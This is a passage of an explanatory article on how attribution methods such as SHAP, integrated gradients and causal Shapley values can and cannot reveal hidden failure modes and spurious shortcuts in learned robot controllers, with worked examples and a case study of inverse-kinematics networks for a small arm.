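# Using explanations to discover hidden failure modes in learned robotic control

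## Learned controllers and the failures that test scores hide

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a function that turns a robot's inputs into joint angles, torques or movements, with parameters set by training rather than by an engineer's equations. Developers usually judge a controller by its success rate over a set of test runs, which does not show where the failures occur or which inputs led to them. A controller can therefore score well and still have a hidden failure mode, a repeatable way of failing that the average does not reveal. For example, it may miss every object in one corner of the table, or work only while the camera stays where it was during training.

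Explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Some researchers hope to use them before a robot goes into use to find failures that test scores miss. In *Explainable Neural Inverse Kinematics for Obstacle-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) claim that these methods "can illuminate hidden failure modes". How true this is depends a good deal on the controller and on what counts as finding a failure.

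### Four kinds of controller

The simplest kind solves inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put the robot's hand in a given pose (position and orientation). Classical solvers often work by repeated correction, which takes time and can oscillate near singularities, arm configurations in which the hand loses a direction of motion. A neural solver computes the angles in one pass. The basic network that Chen, Tsai and colleagues study takes seven numbers, three for position and four for a quaternion (a standard encoding of orientation), and returns four joint angles for a small, cheap arm. Four joints cannot set position and orientation independently, so the seven inputs are partly redundant, and a network could compute the same angle from different inputs.

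A reinforcement-learning policy that acts on measured states also takes a short list of named numbers, typically joint angles, joint velocities and the position of a target, and returns torques or joint movements at every time step. During training, the policy is not shown the right action. It tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions with the highest expected total reward (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*). If using an odd input happens to bring in reward, nothing in this procedure discourages it.

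A visuomotor policy's main inputs are camera images, not named variables. It often also takes proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joints and hand position), and it outputs movements. Most learn by imitation, in which people steer the robot through a task and the network learns to reproduce their actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large visuomotor policy that also takes an instruction in words. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists factors that still disrupt VLAs, including lighting, the phrasing of the instruction and irrelevant features of the surroundings, and notes that designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open models nevertheless succeed in 93 to 98% of runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

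### Workspace and closed loop

The workspace is the set of positions and orientations that the robot's hand can reach. Training data rarely cover it evenly, so a controller's accuracy can vary from one part of it to another.

Controllers also differ in whether one error affects the next. When an inverse-kinematics solver handles separate queries, an error of two degrees at one pose has no effect on the next. The other three kinds of controller normally run in closed loop, where each action changes the controller's next input. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how errors commonly grow in this setting. A small error takes the robot to a state that the demonstrator seldom visited, where the policy has little basis for acting, so its next error tends to be larger.

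Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write the bad case as an inequality. Leaving out constants, and with $T$ the number of steps,

$$\text{error over the policy's own run} \gtrsim C^{T} \times \text{error on the demonstrator's states}, \qquad C > 1.$$

If $C$ were 1.05, the factor after 100 steps would be about 130, so a policy that fit the demonstrations very well could still perform badly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this growth can occur even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In the paper's simulation of one such system, sending no command at all eventually did better than every learned policy tested.

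That is a worst case, built for a proof about smooth policies with at most simple random noise. The problem is often less severe on real arms. Zhang and colleagues point out that many have a low-level controller that keeps pulling the hand towards the commanded position, and that a policy can then limit the growth of errors by executing several actions before taking a new observation. The form of the command seems to matter too. Cui and colleagues rotated the frame in which the simulated arm carried out its commands, as a badly calibrated camera would. The success rate of X-VLA, a model that outputs absolute target poses, fell from 0.976 to 0.968, while the rates of the other eight models fell to between 0.46 and 0.78. They suggest that an absolute target lets the arm correct the remaining error at the next step, whereas errors in relative movements can add up.

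### How an average conceals a failure

Suppose a tester divides a workspace into twenty equal zones and runs 100 trials in each. Controller A succeeds every time in nineteen zones and fails all 100 trials in the twentieth. Controller B fails five trials in each zone, with no pattern. Both succeed in 1,900 of 2,000 trials, so both score 95%. When B fails, a second attempt usually works, but a robot running A would never pick up a part if the factory kept its parts bin in the twentieth zone.

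A test of only 20 random placements has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of missing A's bad zone entirely and giving A a perfect score.

Real maps can look like this. *No Need to Look!* (2025) tested a simulated arm that finds objects by touch, having it search for a can at 256 positions, five times at each. The paper takes the average success rate of 83.1% as a sign that position hardly matters, yet the rate fell to zero at some positions near the robot's base. Five trials per position is a small sample, but if every position had the average success rate, all five trials at a given position would fail only about once in 7,000 sets of five, so luck is a poor explanation.

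A controller can also fail under conditions that the usual test never includes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to, for example, the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance. Two of the models both scored 95.00% on the undisturbed tasks but 57.38% and 49.67% on the disturbed ones. Another, OpenVLA-OFT, kept roughly two thirds of its normal success rate under other changes to the instruction, but only 0.4% of it when a distracting instruction accompanied the real one. The ranking of models can also change. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the most robust of six models ranked below several of the others on the ordinary benchmark.

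### Spurious features and three other causes

Finding a zone of failure does not identify its cause. One possible cause is that the controller relies on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it. That correlation may not hold when the controller is deployed.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Let $u$ stand for the factors that determine the correct action $y$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for everything else, such as the camera's viewpoint. The correct action depends only on $u$, so $p(y \mid u,v) = p(y \mid u)$. If $u$ and $v$ vary independently in the training data, $v$ carries no information about the action, but if they vary together, a policy can lower its training error by using $v$.

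Robot data are prone to this because laboratories collect them in separate batches, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. For two equally large batches that share no tasks or viewpoints, Xing and colleagues derive the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$ (0 for no connection, 1 for a complete one) as $4/(D+4)$, where $D$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the batches, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per batch, $D$ is 0 and the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each batch, $D$ is 8 and the normalised mutual information falls to a third.

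They also produced the problem on a real arm. They trained π0, a well-known VLA, to follow one instruction with one object from viewpoint A, and a second instruction with a second object from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot tended to carry out the first. It succeeded in 20% of trials in which the pairings of instruction and viewpoint were swapped.

Machine-learning papers use "spurious" in several senses. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) finds that they seldom use the statistical definition, a link that is not causal. Instead, they use the word for links that seem irrelevant, fail on new data, differ from what a person would use, or do harm. A non-causal link can still be dependable. Moonlight does not cause tides, but the moon's phase affects both, so a model could predict one from the other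 for a very long time. For a robot, the main concern is that a link can break.

Three other causes can produce a similar-looking hole in the map, and each calls for a different remedy.

The first is too little data in a region. *DemoGen* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained a visuomotor policy to press a button and tested it at 441 placements. The policy worked in roughly the areas around the demonstrated placements, and those areas shrank when the button was smaller. More demonstrations would help there, but spreading a fixed number more widely may not. *ComManip* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better results by concentrating the demonstrations in one compact region and then moving the robot's base until the object appeared where it had in training. This raised the average success rate of one policy, ACT, from 11.0% to 59.2% over six tasks.

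Physical limits also cause failures. Some poses are out of reach or would need a joint to turn further than it can, and training can't change that. A sensible check is whether any controller can do the task in those conditions. Cui and colleagues accepted a test condition only if one of the models, or a controller that knew the details of the disturbance, had solved it.

Sensor or motor noise tends to cause scattered failures. Repeating the same trial helps distinguish these from a hidden failure mode, which recurs across repeats instead of appearing in only some of them.

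The causes overlap. π0 had no training data that combined viewpoint A with the second instruction, so its failure there could also be called a shortage of data. But the robot did the wrong task rather than fumbling the right one, which points to a shortcut. Both kinds of failure count as zero in a success rate, which is presumably why Xing and colleagues also had people rate how far each policy followed the viewpoint.

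### Four claims about a feature

Three tools can help to separate these causes. Attribution scores each input by its contribution to one output of the controller. SHAP, a common family of attribution methods, estimates Shapley values, which come from a fair-division rule in game theory. Visualisation shows a person the scores, often as a heatmap over the camera image. Heatmaps can also show attention weights, which are a network's internal weighting of its inputs. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a scene or an internal value to see whether the action changes.

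Any of them might support one or more of four claims:

1. Reliance: the controller's output depends on the feature.
2. Spuriousness: that dependence will break in conditions one can foresee.
3. Consequence: when it breaks, the task fails in closed loop.
4. Repair: a redesign removes the failure without adding another.

Published results conflict on how much VLAs rely on the hand pose they receive as an input. When Chen, Li and colleagues added noise to this input, the seven models kept on average only 39% of their normal success rate. Cui and colleagues also added noise to it, but the pooled success rate barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931. Both groups tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Differences in the noise, the trained versions or the test set-up may account for the conflict. An unchanged success rate also does not rule out reliance, since the actions may have changed without spoiling the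 task.

A controller's reliance on a feature does not show that the feature is spurious, because every controller has to rely on something. Blocking part of the camera's view was the most damaging disturbance in the tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, but a robot that needs to see a cup should do badly when something hides the cup. Similarly, a high attribution score on one of an inverse-kinematics network's seven inputs is not evidence of a spurious feature, because all seven describe the pose to be reached. Calling a feature spurious requires knowledge from outside the controller about what determines the right action and what is likely to change where the robot will work.

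A spurious dependence may break without doing any damage. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, notes that spurious features are not always harmful, and Agia observes that a difference in what a robot sees need not lead to failure. In closed loop, a policy that starts its reach in slightly the wrong direction may correct itself from the next image, or it may drift into states it has never seen. Somebody has to run the robot or a simulation of it to find out which will happen, because a score computed for a single moment is not enough to tell.

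Demonstrating a failure does not show how to remove it. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut disappeared and success in the swapped trials rose from 20% to 75%. In a simulated experiment, they went from two viewpoints to ten but gave each task its own. Success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero, even though the training data was more varied, because every task was tied to a viewpoint. A repair can also work for some changes and not others. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had further training on altered scenes. With the camera turned, the further-trained version had a success rate of 0.867, against 0.701 for the original. With the arm's commands rotated, a fault that no camera image shows directly, the two versions were within 0.02 of each other.

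## What attribution scores compute and what they can prove

Attribution methods can differ widely in how they divide a controller's output among its inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

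A small example makes the assumptions visible. Suppose a controller turns one joint towards an object. Input $x_1$ is the object's position, which fully determines the right command, $u = x_1$. Input $x_2$ is the position of a coloured marker. Each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. The marker moved with the object in every training run, so $x_2$ always equalled $x_1$, and the controller learned

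$$u = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2.$$

This controller makes no errors on the training data. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ it correctly outputs 1. But if the marker goes missing in use and its reading drops to 0, the output falls to $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$. A sound controller, $u = x_1$, would still output 1. The two controllers give the same output in every test with the marker in its usual place, so it would be useful if we could distinguish them by their attribution scores.

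### Gradients and relevance propagation

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial u/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. It is 0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. The method requires a differentiable controller and measures only the effect of tiny changes. Where a network's output has levelled off, the gradient is near zero even if a larger input change would greatly alter the output.

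Integrated gradients covers larger changes by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called completeness. The gradients are constant between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, so the scores are again 0.2 and 0.8. The scores depend on the baseline, and both would be zero with a baseline of $(1,1)$. Sarpong and Commey list all-zero inputs, the average input and samples of training data among the common choices. All zeros can be a poor choice for a robot because a quaternion of four zeros does not describe any orientation.

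Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, a common version of the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\,R_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The assumption is that each unit should share its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it. In the example there is one unit with relevance 1, so $x_1$ receives $0.2/1$ and $x_2$ receives $0.8/1$.

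Other versions of the rule treat positive and negative contributions separately and can give different scores. Sarpong and Commey note that on ReLU networks without bias terms, a common type, the version above reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input. When heatmaps from these two methods agree for this reason, they provide only one piece of evidence.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a controller performs when someone shuffles one input across the data set, which breaks its link with everything else:

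$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(X^{(j)}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(X))\big].$$

Here $y$ is the right action, $L$ is the error measure and $X^{(j)}$ is the data with input $j$ shuffled. With squared error, shuffling $x_1$ produces an error of 0.2 times the difference between two unrelated positions. The square of that difference averages 2, so the importance of $x_1$ is $0.04 \times 2 = 0.08$. For $x_2$ it is $0.64 \times 2 = 1.28$. The sound controller would get 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

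The method requires a known correct action or another measure of performance, such as reward. It also gives each input a single score for the whole data set, so if the controller's reliance on an input matters only in one corner of the workspace, the score may barely reflect it.

"Importance" can also describe the data instead of the controller. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines conditional importance as the predictive value that an input adds once all other inputs are known. It is zero for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, because each makes the other redundant. The paper also defines marginal importance, which compares a prediction from one input with a constant prediction, and this is 1 for both. Changing the controller's weights would not change either measure, so neither can show which input the controller uses.

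### Shapley values

Shapley values treat the inputs as players who join a team one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The score of input $j$ is the average change in $v$ when it joins, taken over all orders of joining. With $n$ inputs,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

There are only two orders with two inputs, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]$.

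Only this rule satisfies four axioms. The scores add up to the difference from the average output, inputs with equal contributions get equal scores, an input that never contributes gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. The axioms do not specify $v(S)$. A network needs a value for every input, so computing $v(S)$ requires substitute values for the inputs missing from $S$.

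Marginal Shapley values fill the gaps with values from the data at large, whatever the known inputs are: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing inputs. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ in the example,

- $v(\varnothing) = 0$
- $v(\{1\}) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$
- $v(\{2\}) = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$
- $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$

So $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.2$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.8$. For the sound controller, $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$.

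Conditional Shapley values draw the missing inputs from their distribution given the known ones, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If $x_1$ is 1, then $x_2$ must be 1, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$, and $v(\{2\}) = 1$ for the same reason. Both scores are then $\tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.5$.

For the sound controller, $v(\{1\})$ is 1, and $v(\{2\})$ is also 1 because a marker at 1 implies an object at 1. The scores are again 0.5 and 0.5, although this controller never uses the marker.

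### When the output is several joint commands

An explanation of a classifier usually covers the score of one chosen class, and a positive contribution counts in favour of that class. A controller $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$ has $m$ outputs, so the gradient is a matrix with one row per joint. A network that maps seven inputs to four joint angles has 28 scores at every pose.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that merging the scores for different outputs into one score per input breaks at least one of the four Shapley axioms, as extended to several outputs. The only rule that satisfies all four is to compute ordinary Shapley values for each output separately, as Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) did for a lever-pulling robot in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*.

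Merging an input's scores across joints causes practical problems. If an input contributes +0.3 radians at the shoulder and −0.3 at the elbow, the sum is zero. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation but gives a radian the same weight at every joint. An error of 0.1 radians at a joint 40 cm from the hand moves the hand by about 4 cm, while the same error at a wrist 5 cm away moves it by half a centimetre. A developer who cares about the hand can compute its position along one axis and attribute that number. This satisfies the axioms, but for a bent arm the result is not a simple sum of the joint scores.

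The sign of a score is also less informative here. A positive score for a joint angle means that the input pushed the angle above its reference value, which may be right or wrong. If a command equals the reference, the scores add up to zero however much the controller depends on its inputs. In the example, every Shapley value is zero for both controllers at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$.

### The dispute between marginal and conditional values

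*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the main case for marginal values. It separates the features of an object in the world from the numbers given to an algorithm. The features may depend on one another, but anyone can change one number and leave the rest alone. Setting the inputs in $S$ this way and averaging the output gives exactly the marginal $v(S)$. The paper also proves that an input can have a nonzero conditional score even when the function does not depend on it. The proof uses an example much like the sound controller above, with $f = x_1$ and two binary inputs that are always equal.

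The objection to marginal values is that they require the controller's output on unfamiliar inputs. To compute $v(\{1\})$, the method pairs an object at 1 with markers at other positions, and no such pair occurred in training. The controller here is linear, so its behaviour on those pairs is predictable, but a neural network could output almost anything. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a data set that records age and whether someone has a driving licence, where marginal sampling can create licensed drivers under 16. He notes that permutation methods have the same problem.

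An explanation method can thus produce off-manifold inputs, which could not occur on the real robot. For example, when a quaternion represents an orientation, the squares of its four components must add up to 1. If a method takes the first component from $(1,0,0,0)$ and the rest from $(0,1,0,0)$, it gets $(1,1,0,0)$, which isn't a valid orientation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that sampling each missing input separately makes the problem worse, yet analysts in its study rated that version the clearest.

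Rozenfeld accepts the objection but regards it as a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation can reduce. He considers the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed", since it treats each correlation as if the inputs caused each other. For a linear controller with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the inputs, his formula gives, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$,

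$$\phi_1 = \Big(1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\Big)\beta_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 ,$$

and the same with the subscripts exchanged for $\phi_2$. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, as before. With $\rho = 0.9$, the shortcut controller would get 0.47 and 0.53 and the sound one 0.55 and 0.45. In practice one has to estimate the conditional distribution from data, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, and an estimation error could easily swamp a gap of 0.08.

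Researchers have not settled on whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. That paper calls conditional values standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, compute marginal values by default. A robotics paper that reports "SHAP values" without specifying which kind omits essential information.

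There is a stronger case for using marginal values than conditional values to find spurious features. Conditional values depend only on how the controller behaves on inputs like those in its training data. If two controllers agree on all such inputs, their exact conditional scores are identical, even if the controllers are nonlinear. So when a shortcut works perfectly on the training data, conditional values cannot reveal whether the controller relies on it.

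The objection about strange inputs also conflates two cases, both of which marginal sampling produces. An object at 1 with a marker reading of 0 never occurred in training but will occur as soon as somebody removes the marker, whereas a quaternion of the wrong length will never come from a working robot. A sensible compromise is to treat the four components of a quaternion as a single player, so that they always come from the same pose, while letting the marker vary separately from the object. This requires some knowledge of which links between inputs are physical laws and which come from how the data was collected.

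### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues object to both approaches in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). They argue that conditional values ignore the difference between observing an input's value and setting it, and that marginal values miss indirect effects, in which one input changes the output by changing another input. In their example, a model predicted similar numbers of bicycle rentals for two days at about 13°C, one in October and one in December. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13°C is cold for October and warm for December in their data.

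Their alternative is $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where "do" means setting the inputs in $S$ by intervention and letting any effects on the other inputs follow. This requires a causal ordering, which lists which inputs can affect which others. The ordering may put several inputs on the same level, but then the user must specify whether they influence one another or have a common cause.

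The ordering makes a large difference in the two-input example. Suppose the marker is stuck to the object. Moving the object also moves the marker, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. Peeling off the marker and moving it leaves the object in place, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.8$. The scores are $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4$.

Suppose the marker is on a plate that carries the object. Moving the plate moves both, but lifting the object does not move the plate. Then $v(\{1\}) = 0.2$ and $v(\{2\}) = 1$, and the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. If the object and the marker are both on a conveyor belt instead, moving either by hand does not move the other, and the result is the same as for marginal values.

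| Method, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ | Shortcut controller ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Sound controller ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley, object moves marker | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| Causal Shapley, marker moves object | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley, common cause | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

An asymmetric version counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. With the marker stuck to the object, it gives 1 and 0 for both controllers, so the scores don't reveal the shortcut. They are defensible as an account of what happens when the object moves, but they don't help someone find a bad dependence inside the network.

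Janzing and colleagues can reply to the bicycle example that indirect effects occur in the world outside the algorithm, and that a study of the algorithm needs only its inputs. Heskes and colleagues would answer that people want explanations that reflect how the world works. Each position seems right for its own purpose. A developer should prefer the marginal version to learn what the network computes, but include the indirect effects to predict the effect of moving an object.

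The obvious weakness is the need for an ordering. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal arrangements that produce the same data, so data alone cannot always identify the right one. This limits methods such as *Causal SHAP* (2025), which obtains its causal graph by causal discovery. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) leaves the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

Rozenfeld counters that methods with no explicit causal structure still rely on hidden causal assumptions. Robot engineers are also better placed than most people to supply a causal ordering, since they know, for instance, that the joint angles determine the position of the hand.

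### Whether a score shows what a controller has learned

Several researchers doubt that attribution can show what a model has learned, even when the method is well chosen. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) and *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) base much of their argument on suppressor variables, which are inputs that a model uses to cancel noise in other inputs. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

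A good model may need an input that, on its own, carries no information about the right output. If a camera sways, the measured position of an object is $m = y + s$, where $y$ is the true position and $s$ is the sway, which a sensor measures directly. The right controller is $u = m - s$, even though $s$ alone carries no information about where the object is. Similarly, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that an image model could use the background to correct for lighting.

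The next premise is that attribution methods give such inputs substantial scores. In the camera example, suppose the object is at 1 and the sway is −1. The measured position is then $m = 0$, and the controller correctly outputs $0 - (-1) = 1$. If the object's position and the sway both have a mean of zero, the marginal Shapley values are 0 for the measured position and 1 for the sway sensor. The conditional values are 0.5 each if the distributions are also symmetric.

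Martin and Haufe give a medical example in which both breakfast and diabetes raise blood glucose. A large breakfast gets a negative score for diabetes because it is another explanation for a high reading. Their method, cc-Shapley, sets the other inputs by intervention instead of observing them, and gives breakfast a score of about zero. It needs a causal graph too.

A high score for the sway sensor is still correct if it is taken to show only that the controller relies on the sensor. If the sensor sticks at 0, the output falls from 1 to 0 and the robot misses, which someone looking for hidden failure modes would want to know. A method that gave the sensor a score of zero because it is unrelated to $y$ would describe the data correctly but omit a dependence that can cause failures. The suppressor argument is therefore much stronger against inferring that a feature is spurious than against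 inferring that the controller relies on it.

Attribution scores alone do not separate a suppressor from a shortcut. The sway sensor scores 1 and the marker 0.8, but only the marker's influence is a defect. In the training data, the marker's position correlates with the right command and the sway does not, so a simple correlation check helps tell them apart.

Martin and Haufe point out that such one-at-a-time checks can miss inputs that matter only in combination. If two independent inputs are each −1 or +1 with equal probability and the right output is their product, neither input alone predicts the output. (Their own example uses 0 and 1, for which each input does carry some information.) Correlations in the training data also can't show that the object matters and the marker doesn't, because the two are identical in that data.

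Clark and colleagues argue from experiments that attribution scores mostly follow whatever stands out in an image, regardless of what the model has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained under the first condition learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

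Then they applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. The watermarked area received about twice the average score per pixel in all three conditions. The watermark's presence in the image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in its relative score, while its role in training, as a useful clue or an irrelevant mark, explained only 2 or 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave it the highest scores.

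This is serious evidence against reading a bright patch on a heatmap as a learned shortcut, but it has limits, most of which Clark and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one type of network with default settings. The useful watermark also scored slightly but consistently higher than the irrelevant one, so learning had some effect on the scores.

The result may also come partly from the baseline. Reversing the colour code so that dark pixels had the high numbers led three of the five methods, including integrated gradients, to give the watermark lower scores instead of higher ones in at least two of the three conditions. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so with a baseline of zero, a pixel near zero must score near zero, whatever its effect. The result may not carry over to a controller with seven named inputs, which has no edges or bright patches and only 128 possible sets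 of known inputs, few enough to compute Shapley values without sampling the sets. Researchers have also tested the same worry by comparing heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from networks with random weights.

If a function does not depend on an input, its gradient, integrated-gradients score and exact marginal Shapley value for that input are all zero. A nonzero score from any of these methods therefore proves that the function depends on the input somewhere, though perhaps only in situations the robot will never encounter. The converse does not hold, since a score can be zero even when the function uses the input. Conditional and causal Shapley values cannot prove dependence, because they can be nonzero for an input the function ignores.

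A score of zero proves less, because the controller may still depend on that input. Consider a controller that computes $u = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$. It is perfect on the training data, where $x_1 = x_2$ and the square is zero. At $(1,1)$ its gradients are 1 and 0, and so are its integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. Its marginal Shapley values are also 1 and 0, because the effects of the square cancel when averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. All three methods therefore give it the same scores as the sound controller. But changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. Permutation importance would detect this dependence, and so would changing $x_2$ and looking at the output.

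### From one output to a whole run

The two-input example also shows why even an accurate score for one moment cannot settle how a closed-loop run will end.

Let $x_1$ now be the remaining distance $d$ between the hand and the object, and let each step move the hand by half the command, so that $d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.5\,u_t$. With the marker in place the distance halves at every step. The marginal score of the marker at $d = 1$ is 0.8, and this number is compatible with very different outcomes when the link between marker and object breaks:

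- If the marker's reading drops to 0, then $u = 0.2d$ and $d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t$. The hand still reaches the object, only slowly. About 35% of the distance remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50.
- If the reading sticks at 1, then $d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t - 0.4$. The hand overshoots and settles four units beyond the object.
- If the reading changes sign, as it might with a mirrored image, then $u = -0.6d$ and $d_{t+1} = 1.3\,d_t$. After 10 steps the hand is nearly 14 times as far away as at the start.

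Whether the task fails depends on how the reading goes wrong, how the arm responds and how long the robot has to finish. The formula for $\phi_2$ includes none of these, so the score does not determine the outcome. Even a small score does not rule out failure, because small errors can grow over a run.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about failures that consist of a pattern, using the hypothetical example of a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. Each choice of the song may be reasonable, so an explanation of any single choice would miss the fault. The paper proposes defining a behaviour as a number computed from the whole policy, such as the average probability of a certain action over a fixed set of observations. This number can capture repetition, but it deliberately leaves out the consequences of the actions, so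 it can't show that a task fails.

SVERL-P comes closer by attributing the agent's performance to features of the state. But estimating performance takes real or simulated runs, and if the marker still moves with the object in every run, the shortcut controller will perform perfectly.

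## Case studies of controllers with named numerical inputs

An inverse-kinematics network is one of the easiest learned controllers to check because it has only a few named inputs, and the correct joint angles for any reachable pose follow from geometry. In December 2025, Chen, Tsai and colleagues applied several explanation methods to three such networks. They based their claim about hidden failure modes on the results, which they also saw as a guide to better designs.

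### Three networks for one small arm

The networks are for the OpenManipulator-X, a small arm with four joints and a gripper. Its manufacturer, ROBOTIS, gives its reach as 380 mm. The base joint turns about a vertical axis, and the shoulder, elbow and wrist bend within a single vertical plane.

The seven inputs to each network are the target's position $(x, y, z)$ and quaternion $(q_x, q_y, q_z, q_w)$. The Original network comes from *IKNet*, a public code repository by the developer youtalk. It passes all seven numbers through five layers that shrink from 400 units to 50. The Improved network is smaller, with hidden sizes of 128 and 64, and has residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. The Focused network handles position and orientation in separate branches of 64 units before combining them. Its designers reasoned that position mainly affects how the arm reaches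 and orientation mainly affects the wrist.

youtalk trained the Original design on five minutes of data, recorded while someone moved the real arm by hand. On another minute of such data the average joint error was 0.0069 radians, which at full reach would move the hand by less than 3 mm. Chen and colleagues trained their three networks on synthetic poses, penalising errors in position and orientation and any joint angle beyond its limit.

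They then scored the inputs in two ways. The first, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs for different subsets of inputs. They used it to explain 20 poses, with 50 background poses to fill in missing inputs. The second, a permutation score, is the average absolute change in a joint angle when one input is shuffled across up to 200 poses. Unlike the usual permutation score, it doesn't measure whether the output became more or less accurate.

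Chen and colleagues could have computed exact Shapley values in about two minutes. The calculation needs 128,000 runs of the network (128 subsets × 50 background poses × 20 explained poses), and they cite a speed of a thousand runs per second for such networks on an ordinary processor. They used an approximation because they considered 128 subsets prohibitive. They could also have explained many more than 20 poses, which are very few for a four-dimensional workspace.

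### Seven inputs but four free numbers

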